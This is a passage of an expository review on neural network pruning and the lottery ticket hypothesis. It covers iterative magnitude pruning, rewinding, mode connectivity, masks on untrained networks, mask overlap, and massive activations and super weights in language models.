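The model tolerated much less pruning when weights were removed in larger groups. This is partly because removing a unit removes its important weights along with its unimportant ones. The methods also used different scores to choose what to remove, so group size may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that works without half its weights may fail without a third of its units, so high weight sparsity is poor evidence that individual units don't matter.

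Removing whole layers does less damage when they are near the end of the network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so later layers still receive what earlier ones contributed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) found that in multiple-choice tests, the correct option abruptly overtakes the others at a particular layer. Models could lose layers after this point and still choose correctly, but their performance collapsed when pruning reached the layers before it. The change came at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B. In Qwen3-4B it came at layer 30, with only about 17% of the layers after it, and performance collapsed after relatively few layers were removed.

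Models can lose more with some retraining. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) removed up to 30% of the layers from the end of four language models, then trained the shortened models to produce text embeddings, with almost no loss of performance. They also describe earlier work in which language models lost up to half their layers with little effect on question answering, provided the models were briefly retrained.

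## Sparse subnetworks that can be trained alone

When engineers retrain a pruned network, the surviving weights usually start from the values they learned in the full network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) instead trained a network, removed most of its weights, and reset the rest to the random values they had before training. They then trained the sparse network alone. In small image classifiers, the sparse network matched the full network's accuracy with a few percent of the weights, and often learned faster. This was unexpected because sparse networks trained from scratch had generally done worse than the full networks.

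### The hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin proposed that, before any training, a dense network (one with all its weights) contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task equally well if trained alone. Let θ₀ be the list of random starting weights and m a mask with 1 for each weight to keep and 0 for each weight to remove. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the subnetwork's starting weights, m ⊙ θ₀. If θ₀ is (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and m is (1, 0, 0, 1), the subnetwork starts from (0.3, 0, 0, 0.5), and the two removed weights stay at zero throughout training.

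Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out images after j training steps, and has a test accuracy of a at that point. The subnetwork reaches its own lowest loss after j′ steps, with accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask for which

- j′ ≤ j, so the subnetwork needs no more training steps
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ₀|, where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, so it has far fewer weights

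Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its random starting weights happen to be ones from which it can learn.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists. Finding one confirms it for that network, but a failed search doesn't refute it, because no search can try every mask. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks. For the smallest network in these experiments, which has about 266,000 weights, that number has about 80,000 digits.

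### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin looked for masks by repeating ordinary magnitude pruning and resetting the weights each time:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as sparse as required.

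Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. This is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. The smallest network kept slightly more (51.3%, 21.1% and 3.6%) because the researchers removed only 10% of the output layer's weights per round.

Producing a ticket with 3.6% of the weights therefore means training the network fifteen times before training the ticket itself. Removing all the unwanted weights in a single round takes much less computation and also produced winning tickets, but pruning repeatedly produced smaller ones. This may be because each retraining creates new small weights for the next round to remove, an explanation that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take from earlier research.

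The ticket's weights return to their initial random values, but its mask comes from complete training runs. The ticket could have learned the task from the start, but this method can identify it only after training.

### Winning tickets in small networks

Frankle and Carbin first experimented on a fully connected network that classified MNIST digits, averaging their results over five runs. Sparser tickets learned faster, up to a point. A ticket with 21.1% of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. At 3.6%, or about 9,500 weights, speed and accuracy had both returned to the full network's level.

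To test whether the starting weights mattered or only the mask, the researchers kept each mask and drew new random weights. These networks learned more slowly as they became sparser. Their accuracy fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. At about 21%, the winning ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.5 times as fast as the same subnetwork with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate.

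Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets' advantage doesn't seem to come from starting close to their final values. The selection method probably explains part of the difference, since it keeps weights that end up large, and a weight that starts near zero has to move a long way to become large.

Three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave stronger results. Their tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks, were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and stayed above the original accuracy until about 2% of the weights remained. In two of these networks, moderately pruned versions with new random weights also kept or slightly improved their accuracy, so the choice of which connections to keep may have helped by itself.

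New random weights may also do badly because they don't fit the mask. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so which unit learns which feature depends partly on the random starting weights. A mask may keep the inputs that the seventh unit needs to detect edges, but after a new random start the edge detector might develop in the thirtieth unit instead.

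Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this idea by reordering the mask to suit the new weights. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the reordered masks gave significantly better accuracy on new images than the original masks. These results make the failure of new random weights weaker evidence that the original weights were especially good.

### Trouble with larger networks

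Frankle and Carbin already had difficulty with deeper networks. When they trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at the usual learning rate of 0.1, they found no winning tickets, and the subnetworks did no better with their original starting weights than with new ones. At a rate of 0.01 the original weights helped, but the subnetworks fell slightly short of the full network's accuracy. They found winning tickets only when they raised the rate gradually to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps, a technique called warmup.

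Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, argued that the low learning rate was responsible for the benefit of the original weights. They removed weights from two networks in a single round and trained the survivors on CIFAR-10 at both rates:

| Network and share of weights removed | Learning rate | Accuracy with original starting weights | Accuracy with new random weights |
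|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

At the higher learning rate, the original weights did better than new random weights by less than 0.15 points, which is within the variation between runs. New random weights at the higher rate also did better than the original weights at the lower one. Liu and colleagues suggested that the starting values matter more at a low rate because the final weights stay close to them. Frankle and Carbin replied that the original weights become important only in very sparse networks. With learning-rate warmup, they found winning tickets containing as little as 1.5% of VGG-19's weights, and new random weights did much worse at that size.

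Liu and colleagues mostly removed whole feature maps, and these experiments are more relevant to claims about units than those that removed individual weights. After removing feature maps from VGG-16, they retrained the remaining weights and reached 93.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network of the same smaller shape reached 93.78% when trained from new random weights with about as much computation as the full network's training. On ImageNet, a pruned 34-layer network reached 72.56% and a new one of the same shape reached 73.03%. But when they removed 60% of the individual convolutional weights in a 50-layer network, retraining the remaining weights gave the better result, 76.09% on ImageNet. Training from new random weights gave 74.91%, even with twice as many passes through the data.

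If a method removes a fixed number of feature maps from each layer, the smaller network has the same shape whichever maps it removes. If that shape can learn the task from random weights, good accuracy after retraining is not evidence that the method removed the unimportant units. Xu and colleagues' finding that new language models trained at the smaller size slightly outperformed their pruned and retrained ones supports the same conclusion.

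Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the lottery ticket experiment with a 50-layer ImageNet classifier and an English-to-German translation transformer. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights. Sparse networks trained from either their original starting weights or new random ones performed worse than networks pruned gradually during training, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. Training the networks with new random weights for twice as long narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Gale and colleagues thought the larger networks and harder tasks were the most likely reason for the failure.

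### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, confirmed these failures. They reset very sparse subnetworks to step 0, meaning the original random weights, and trained them with standard settings:

| Network and dataset | Full network | Subnetwork reset to step 0 | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
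| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Only the MNIST subnetwork came close to the full network. In the others, the original starting weights gave little or no advantage over new ones.

The researchers fixed this by saving the full network's weights slightly later, after k steps of training. They then finished training, pruned the network, and reset the remaining weights to their values at step k, a method called rewinding. When k was large enough, all the subnetworks reached the full network's accuracy. This k was still a small part of training, about 500 of 63,000 steps for ResNet-20 and 1,000 for VGG-16. The two ImageNet networks needed five or six passes through the training images, or about 4%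 to 6% of training.

By that stage the weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues called rewound subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets". Rewinding shows that suitable subnetworks exist after the full network has been trained a little, but it doesn't show that they exist before training, as originally claimed.

### Linear mode connectivity

Networks see their training images in a random order, often with random alterations, so two runs from the same starting weights end with different weights. Frankle and colleagues suspected that this randomness explained why some subnetworks failed. To measure its effect, they trained two copies of a network from the same weights with different image orders. If the final weights are W₁ and W₂, the networks on the straight line between them have weights

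W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

with α running from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two trained networks.

The researchers tested 30 points along this line and calculated the error barrier, which is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. If the ends have errors of 8% and 9% and the highest error between them is 9.5%, the barrier is 9.5 − 8.5 = 1 percentage point. When the barrier was below 2 percentage points, they counted the two networks as linearly mode connected and called the starting point stable.

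Two accurate networks can have a high barrier between them. Suppose one detects edges with its first unit and colors with its second, while the other does the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two units that each combine half of an edge detector with half of a color detector, and both may fail to work.

Among the full networks, only the one for MNIST was stable from step 0. For the others, error somewhere on the line rose to the level of random guessing. But VGG-16 became stable after 1.5% of its training, ResNet-20 after 3%, Inception-v3 after 16% and ResNet-50 after 20%. From then on, the order of the images didn't affect which connected region the network ended up in.

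At the sparsities in the table, subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable. Those that failed when reset to step 0 were unstable, and they became stable at about the same rewinding step at which they became accurate. This helps explain the dispute about learning rates. When Frankle and colleagues used a lower learning rate or warmup for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, subnetworks reset to step 0 were stable and as accurate as the full networks trained the same way.

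The connection doesn't prove that instability lowers accuracy, since a little training might improve stability and accuracy separately. It also doesn't hold at every sparsity. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 became stable and reached full accuracy together when 13.4% to 51.2% of the weights remained, and those of VGG-16 did so when 1.5% to 6.9% remained.

Whether the choice of weights mattered depended on how many were kept. ResNet-20 subnetworks with randomly chosen weights could be trained to full accuracy if they kept more than 80% of the weights. Between 80% and 13.4%, only subnetworks found by magnitude pruning could, and below 13.4% none could. VGG-16, which has over 50 times as many weights, was trained on the same task. Its randomly chosen subnetworks reached full accuracy with as little as 16.8% of the weights, and those found by magnitude pruning with as little as 1.2%. The larger network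 could therefore learn the task without most of its weights, even when the removed weights were chosen at random.

### Relearning the pruned network

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that a sparse subnetwork trained alone, or "lottery ticket", mostly returns to a solution that pruning had already found. They pruned networks gradually during training and used the resulting masks to train tickets. For comparison, they also trained networks with the same masks from random weights.

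In the 50-layer ImageNet network, with 80% of the weights removed, the tickets ended about five times closer to the pruned network than the networks from random weights did. (Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared differences between weights.) There was no error barrier between the tickets and the pruned network, but there was one between it and the networks from random weights. The tickets' answers were also similar to those of the pruned network, which had an accuracy of 75.60%:

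| Five networks of each kind | Average accuracy | Answers that differ from the pruned network's | Accuracy of the five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.73% | 9.4% | 76.27% |
| Same mask, random weights | 71.16% | 20.3% | 74.05% |
| Pruned separately from different random weights | 75.65% | 16.2% | 77.80% |

The most useful comparison is with the separately pruned networks, which are about as accurate as the tickets but disagree with the pruned network much more often. The networks in the middle row make more errors, which alone would make them disagree with it more. The last column is further evidence, because combining networks improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Combining separately pruned networks added 2.15 points, compared with 0.54 for tickets.

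The ImageNet tickets started from step 2,000, when the full network might already have been moving toward this solution, but Evci and colleagues found the same pattern in an MNIST network whose tickets started from step 0. They concluded that tickets may succeed because of the pruning method that supplied the mask, not because of anything special about their starting weights. If so, tickets are a poor guide to how sparse networks learn in general, since each one depends on an earlier network that already solved the problem.

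### Spare capacity and redundancy

A ticket's success shows that a small part of the network can learn the task, but not that the same part was doing the task in the full network. Suppose we keep one unit of the three-unit network from the first section and train it alone. Its outgoing weight can triple, so that it adds 3 to the score instead of 1, which restores the original score. The unit can then do the whole task, although no single unit was enough in the original network.

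Training a subnetwork alone can't show whether the removed units were idle in the full network, exact copies of the units that were kept, or necessary to what the full network computed, because the result could be the same in all three cases. It measures how much smaller the network could have been and still learned the task.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained a small network to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on. It reached 97.8% accuracy. Keeping only the largest 25% of the weights in one layer, without retraining, reduced accuracy to 72.5%. When the researchers reset those same weights to their starting values and trained them alone, accuracy reached 96.3%. The remaining connections could therefore learn the task almost as well as the full network, although their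 original trained values depended on the weights that were removed.

The task was simple enough for Bebchuk and Shavit to calculate which units responded to which groups of inputs. The ticket and the full network used the same kinds of pattern, but often in different units. In one case, training moved the detection of a group from a unit that already detected three other groups to a unit that detected fewer. An explanation of what a unit does in the ticket may therefore be wrong for the same unit in the full network. The researchers stress that their findings come from a toy model and may not extend to larger ones.

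Bebchuk and Shavit's result is compatible with the finding that tickets relearn an earlier solution. Evci and colleagues compared tickets with a network that had adapted to losing weights during training, while Bebchuk and Shavit compared them with a dense network that had never lost any. Two sparse networks can closely resemble each other without either working like the dense one.

The ticket experiments give some evidence against one kind of redundancy. In the doctoral thesis *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle (2023) reports that shuffling which weights are missing within each layer lowers a matching subnetwork's accuracy. Shuffling doesn't change the number of weights in each layer, so connections in very sparse networks are not freely interchangeable, even when the network can be retrained.

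### The untested conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also offered a stronger, explicitly untested conjecture that ordinary training of a dense network "seeks out and trains" a subset of well-initialized weights. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a larger network contains more subnetworks and so is more likely to include a good one.

If the conjecture is true, a dense network's computation depends mostly on a small subset of its weights, the ticket. But the lottery ticket experiments train the ticket with all other weights removed. In a dense network, all the weights are trained together, and the update to each depends on the values of the others. A subset that can learn the task alone may therefore perform only part of it when trained with the rest of the network.

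One test of the conjecture is to remove everything outside the subset after dense training, without retraining. If the network depends almost entirely on the subset, accuracy should hardly change. In the toy network it fell by 25 points. Han and colleagues' AlexNet also began to lose accuracy when about a third of its weights remained, although with retraining a ninth was enough to maintain it. These results count against a strong version of the conjecture, in which the other weights contribute almost nothing, but leave open a weaker one, in which the subset contributes most but the network also needs many small contributions from the rest.

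Rewinding also weakens the lottery comparison. In the larger networks, the chosen weights gave no clear advantage at their original random values. They became useful only after training for a while with all the others, so part of what makes these subnetworks trainable comes from that early training rather than from their initial values.

### The hypothesis today

Frankle and Carbin hoped that researchers could learn to reduce the computation needed for training by finding winning tickets early and training only those. This has not worked well. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) notes that the repeated retraining needed to find rewound subnetworks defeats the purpose, and proposes a more direct search. Frankle found that the methods then available for pruning networks before training were useful only for determining the proportion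 of weights to remove from each layer, not which particular weights to keep.

Subnetworks that exactly match the full network's accuracy have also been difficult to find in some newer kinds of model. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models of images and text in which subnetworks with 50% to 70% of the weights removed kept 99% of the full accuracy, which doesn't quite meet the original definition.

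In their position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) judge that the lottery ticket hypothesis is broadly true but has not led to a practical method. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that, although the original paper still had lessons for how to do science, people shouldn't be working on lottery tickets "as a research area". They think the hypothesis has been valuable mainly because it influenced other work, such as methods that adapt a large model to a new task by training only a few of its weights.

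Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that the hypothesis is true, but this fits the later version, with rewinding, better than the original. In larger networks trained with standard settings, searches from step 0 mostly failed, so the original claim remains unproven there. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite mathematical proofs in favor of the hypothesis, but the first of these, as the survey by Liu and colleagues describes it, concerns a different claim. That proof establishes that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, performs about as well as a given smaller network.

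## How many different subnetworks will do

A winning ticket shows that one small part of a network can learn the task by itself. How special that part is depends on how many others would have done as well. There seem to be a great many before training, because a large random network contains subnetworks that classify images well with no change to their weights.

### Masks for untrained networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) used masks that keep the weights with the largest values after training, as Frankle and Carbin had done. They reset the kept weights to their random starting values, set the rest to zero, and tested the network without training it again. It got nearly 40% of MNIST digits right, compared with about 10% for an untrained network without a mask.

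Their explanation is that masking has some of the same effect as training. Suppose a weight starts at 0.3 and training shrinks it to 0.05. The mask sets it to zero because it is now small, and zero is much closer to 0.05 than 0.3 is. To test this, they froze the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero before training the rest. The networks did worse, except at very high sparsity. When they froze at zero only the removed weights that had moved toward zero during training, the networks did at least as well as ordinary tickets.

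The exact starting values of the surviving weights also mattered little. Tickets trained about as well when all the surviving weights in a layer started at the same magnitude, as long as each kept its original sign. A ticket therefore depends much less on lucky starting weights than the lottery comparison implies.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask and left the weights frozen, apart from rescaling each layer to make up for the removed weights. The best masks gave 97.8% accuracy on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same networks with trained weights.

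Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. They kept every weight at its random initial value and trained a score for each one. The network used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, so a weight that was left out could return if its score rose.

| Network | Weights in use | How the weights were set | ImageNet accuracy |
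|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | Trained | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked | 20.6 million | Random signs, equal sizes within a layer | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked | 20.6 million | Random signs and sizes | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, complete | 69 million | Trained | 78.1% |

The untrained subnetwork matched a trained network of about its own size, but not the trained version of the network it came from. It also needed random weights of a particular kind. Although its weights were untrained, the subnetwork's information about ImageNet is in its mask, which was chosen using 100 passes through the labeled images and a decision about each of 69 million weights.

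Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by the number of masks available. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

With q at one in a million and S at ten million, this is about 0.00005. Subnetworks share weights, so their chances aren't independent and the formula is only an illustration. But two of their findings support the idea. Masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, and the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose when they widened the random network but kept the subnetwork the same size, which increased the number of possible subnetworks to search.

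Later searches have found much sparser subnetworks. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) removed 90.5% of the weights from a random Wide ResNet-50 and reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They say the earlier method reached the same accuracy with only half the weights removed. Transformers did less well. One untrained image transformer reached 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87% for a trained one.

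### Adding up random weights

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a large enough random network must contain such subnetworks. The proof starts from a trained target network and looks for a close substitute for each of its weights. If random weights lie between −1 and 1, each has a probability of about ε of falling within ε of a given target weight. Getting within 0.01 therefore takes about 100 candidates, and the mask removes all but the best one. Repeating this for every weight in every layer builds a close copy of the whole target.

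This needs an enormous random network, whose width grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε² for a target with d units per layer and l layers. Here ε is the error allowed in the output. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the required width to roughly d log(dl/ε) by keeping several random weights for each target weight and adding their contributions.

Suppose the target weight is 0.35 and the random weights are 0.62, −0.47, 0.19 and −0.83. The closest single weight is 0.19, which is off by 0.16. But

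0.62 − 0.47 + 0.19 = 0.34

is off by only 0.01. Four weights have 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and ten have 1,024, so with ten random weights the best sum is typically within a few thousandths of the target. Each further weight doubles the number of sums. Making the approximation a thousand times finer therefore takes only about ten more weights, where Malach's method would need a thousand times as many. Pensia and colleagues also proved that for networks with two layers no method can do much better.

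In both proofs the random network has twice as many layers as the target. Copying one weight takes two routes through an extra layer, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, because a unit that turns negative totals into zero can pass on only positive values.

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random network contains approximations to every network of the given size whose weights are not too large. The same random network can therefore contain one subnetwork that recognizes dogs and another that classifies every dog as a plane. We cannot infer what the complete random network does from either subnetwork. In the example above, the four weights add up to −0.49, far from 0.35.

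These theorems concern masks that remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that removing whole units is much less powerful. In a network with one hidden layer, choosing which random units to keep is about as good as leaving all the random units fixed and training only the output weights. Neither method can efficiently approximate even one ordinary unit with well-chosen weights. Removing individual weights can change what each unit responds to, which removing whole units can't do. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect that similarly many groups of units would work.

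### Overlap between masks

If one subnetwork were special, separate searches should keep finding it. Testing this requires knowing how much two masks would overlap by chance. If each keeps a random fraction p of the weights, they have p² of all the weights in common, which is a fraction p of either mask. Another common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. By chance it is

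p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

or about 0.05 for masks that keep 10% of the weights. Sparse masks thus overlap very little even if nothing makes them differ.

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, compared the overlap between tickets with this baseline. They took three convolutional networks, gave each five sets of starting weights, and ran the whole pruning procedure five times from each set. The five runs differed only in the randomness of training, such as the order of the images. In the network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the overlap expected by chance was about 10%. Overlaps in the third and fourth layers were close to that, and those in the small first layer were at most 26%. Results were similar for CIFAR-10, and when the masks kept half the weights, where accuracy was still near its best.

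The chance-level overlap looks like strong evidence that tickets are not unique, but it is surprising and needs replication. Weights that start large tend to end large, so runs from the same starting weights should keep some of the same ones. But Grosse and Backes found almost no correlation between starting and final weights in these runs, and a different image order alone seems unlikely to erase the influence of the starting weights so completely. When they partly fixed the randomness, the correlations in the two small networks were mostly above 0.65, and overlaps on Fashion-MNIST rose to between 25% and 70%.

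They also checked whether the tickets were really one network with its units in a different order, and rejected this explanation because no two tickets gave identical outputs, as reordered copies would. But this test rules out only exact copies. Two tickets could still contain nearly the same feature detectors in different units, and comparing their masks would make them look unrelated.

The pruning method also affects which subnetwork remains. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, pruned small MNIST networks in several ways from the same starting weights. Different methods produced subnetworks that had similar accuracy but overlapped little and made different mistakes. Removing the channels with the smallest weights was only marginally better than removing random channels. Paganini and Forde thought either the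 channels were highly redundant or the size of their weights was a poor guide to importance. Retraining after each round of pruning could also explain the small difference.

Different search methods find more similar subnetworks when the network is already trained. *Lottery Jackpots Exist in Pre-trained Models* (2021) describes a search for good masks in a pretrained ResNet-50 without changing its weights. With about 90% of the weights removed, the mask it found overlapped by more than 95% with the one from magnitude pruning. Two random masks of that size would share 10% of their kept weights, or match on 82% of all weights if weights removed by both also count. The overlap is well above chance by either measure, as we would expect if training had made some weights much more important than others.

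Which parts survive pruning can be less consistent when the parts are larger, such as attention heads. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) compared which heads survived after five separate fine-tuning runs on the same task. Agreement between runs was 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most heads had low importance scores at any stage of pruning, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well.

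Connections that recur across successful subnetworks aren't always evidence that one subnetwork is special. In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) bred masks for untrained networks by combining and mutating successful ones, and they show an example in which some connections appear in most of the masks. But masks bred from one population have common ancestors, so they may have inherited these connections.

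### Random subsets in fine-tuning

A recent result seems to show the same abundance in language models. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The models attempted tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and training made successful responses more likely. The researchers trained only a random 1% of the weights. They tried 20 different random selections, and nearly all of them matched or beat full fine-tuning.

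The main finding is that almost all of the random masks worked. The researchers also count the masks' average Jaccard similarity of 0.005 as evidence against a single privileged subnetwork, but the formula above gives that value for any random masks with p = 0.01.

However, the other 99% of the weights stayed in the model, frozen at their pretrained values, and took part in every calculation, so the experiment doesn't show that any 1% of the model can do the task. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 contributions of 0.01 each, or 10 in total, and fine-tuning has to raise it to 10.5. Increasing any ten contributions by 0.05 is enough, but removing the other 990 would leave a score of 0.6. Many subsets can make the same adjustment to a model even if none of them can replace it, so testing for redundancy would require removing the other weights. The pruning results suggest that the model would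 then perform badly, since the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 became almost useless when it lost 90% of its weights in one shot.

Adewuyi and colleagues offer the explanation that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behavior only slightly and in few independent ways. They estimated about 44 independent directions for the smaller model on one task, while a random 1% of its weights gives nearly 5 million numbers to adjust. This can't be the full explanation, because performance dropped sharply once only about 0.01% of the weights were trainable, which is still some 49,000 numbers. Location also mattered somewhat, since training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer worked less well than spreading them through the model. Runs with random masks also collapsed more often than full fine-tuning.

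### The same patterns in different units

Masks that look unrelated may still preserve something in common, possibly codes like those Bebchuk and Shavit looked for in a toy network that detects groups of four active inputs. A code is a pattern of positive and negative responses to the four inputs of a group. For example, a unit that responds positively to all four can help detect that the whole group is on.

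Codes often moved to different units when a ticket was retrained, so the researchers consistently recovered fewer of the full network's codes when they required each code to appear in the same unit (a row in their weight table) than when they accepted it in any unit. They concluded that a ticket preserves a family of codes but not the particular units that carry them. Several masks can also work for the same ticket. The network mixes its inputs before they reach these units, so each weight affects a unit's response to many inputs, and different sets of weights can produce similar patterns.

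This doesn't make all masks equal. Bebchuk and Shavit compared several ways of using 256 weights in one layer of a harder version of the task:

| Layer | Weights | Accuracy | Full network's codes found in the same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, all weights | 256 | 70.7% | not applicable |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 20% |
| 32 units, ticket mask | 256 | 76.7% | 53% |
| 32 units, all weights | 512 | 77.1% | 100% |

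The ticket nearly matched the full layer and did better than the random mask, so its mask contained useful information. Yet almost half of the full network's codes were missing from their original units.

### Abundance and redundancy

A small subnetwork that works is therefore not necessarily the one that the full network uses, so an explanation based on a few units may not describe how the full network works. The subnetwork found also depends on the search method. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) hid very sparse solutions in random networks and tested whether pruning methods could find them. They concluded that the methods probably limit how sparse the tickets are, so the smallest subnetwork found so far may be much larger than the smallest that exists.

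Finding many workable subnetworks doesn't settle whether a trained network is redundant. The network may contain several parts that already do the same job, or there may have been many ways to build a solution from the random weights, of which training used only one. Ten random weights can be combined into 1,024 subsets, and several of the subset sums may be close to the target, but that doesn't mean the network contains duplicate parts.

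To tell these apart, researchers have to start from the trained network, keep one part at its trained values, remove the rest and test what remains without retraining. If a second, non-overlapping part also passes, the network is redundant for that task. The clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide final layers nearly meet this standard, since random groups of units could classify the training images with the original output weights. Winning tickets fail it because they are retrained, masks on random weights because there is no trained network to test, and the fine-tuning experiments because nothing was removed.

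## Units and weights whose removal is catastrophic

Many language models can lose half their weights and still answer most questions correctly, but some stop producing coherent text when they lose a single weight. Researchers found such weights while studying a few enormous activations in these models.

### Massive activations

A transformer's layers pass along a running total for each token, which is a list of several thousand numbers, one per channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few of these numbers are far larger than the rest. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, a typical value had a magnitude of about 0.2, and the largest was over 2,500. The researchers call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. This model had at most four massive values per text, in two fixed channels,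 at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30, regardless of the text.

The researchers replaced the massive values in the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally:

| Massive activations | 7B model: perplexity | 7B model: accuracy | 13B model: perplexity | 13B model: accuracy |
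|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm.

Replacing these activations with their average does no harm, so the model doesn't depend on their small variations. Setting them to zero damages the model, which shows that it depends on the constant value itself, much as it depends on its biases. An experimenter who tested only averages would conclude that these activations don't matter.

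The constant matters partly because of normalization. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, the model rescales a token's d channels:

normalized x = √d × x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Suppose there are 4,096 channels, each with a magnitude of 0.2. Then ‖x‖ is 12.8 and every normalized value has a magnitude of 1. If one channel rises to 2,500, ‖x‖ is about 2,500, so that channel becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.005. The next layer receives almost the same input from this token whatever word it represents.

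An attention head divides its attention among tokens in shares that add up to 1, so it must always attend to something. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations receive most of the attention and contribute nearly the same value at every position, which gives the head a constant default output. When they trained a version of GPT-2 with a learned constant built into each head, it performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

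### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activation in Llama-7B largely to one weight. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, ends with an output matrix that multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the products to the channels. For channel j the result is

yⱼ = Σ wⱼₖxₖ

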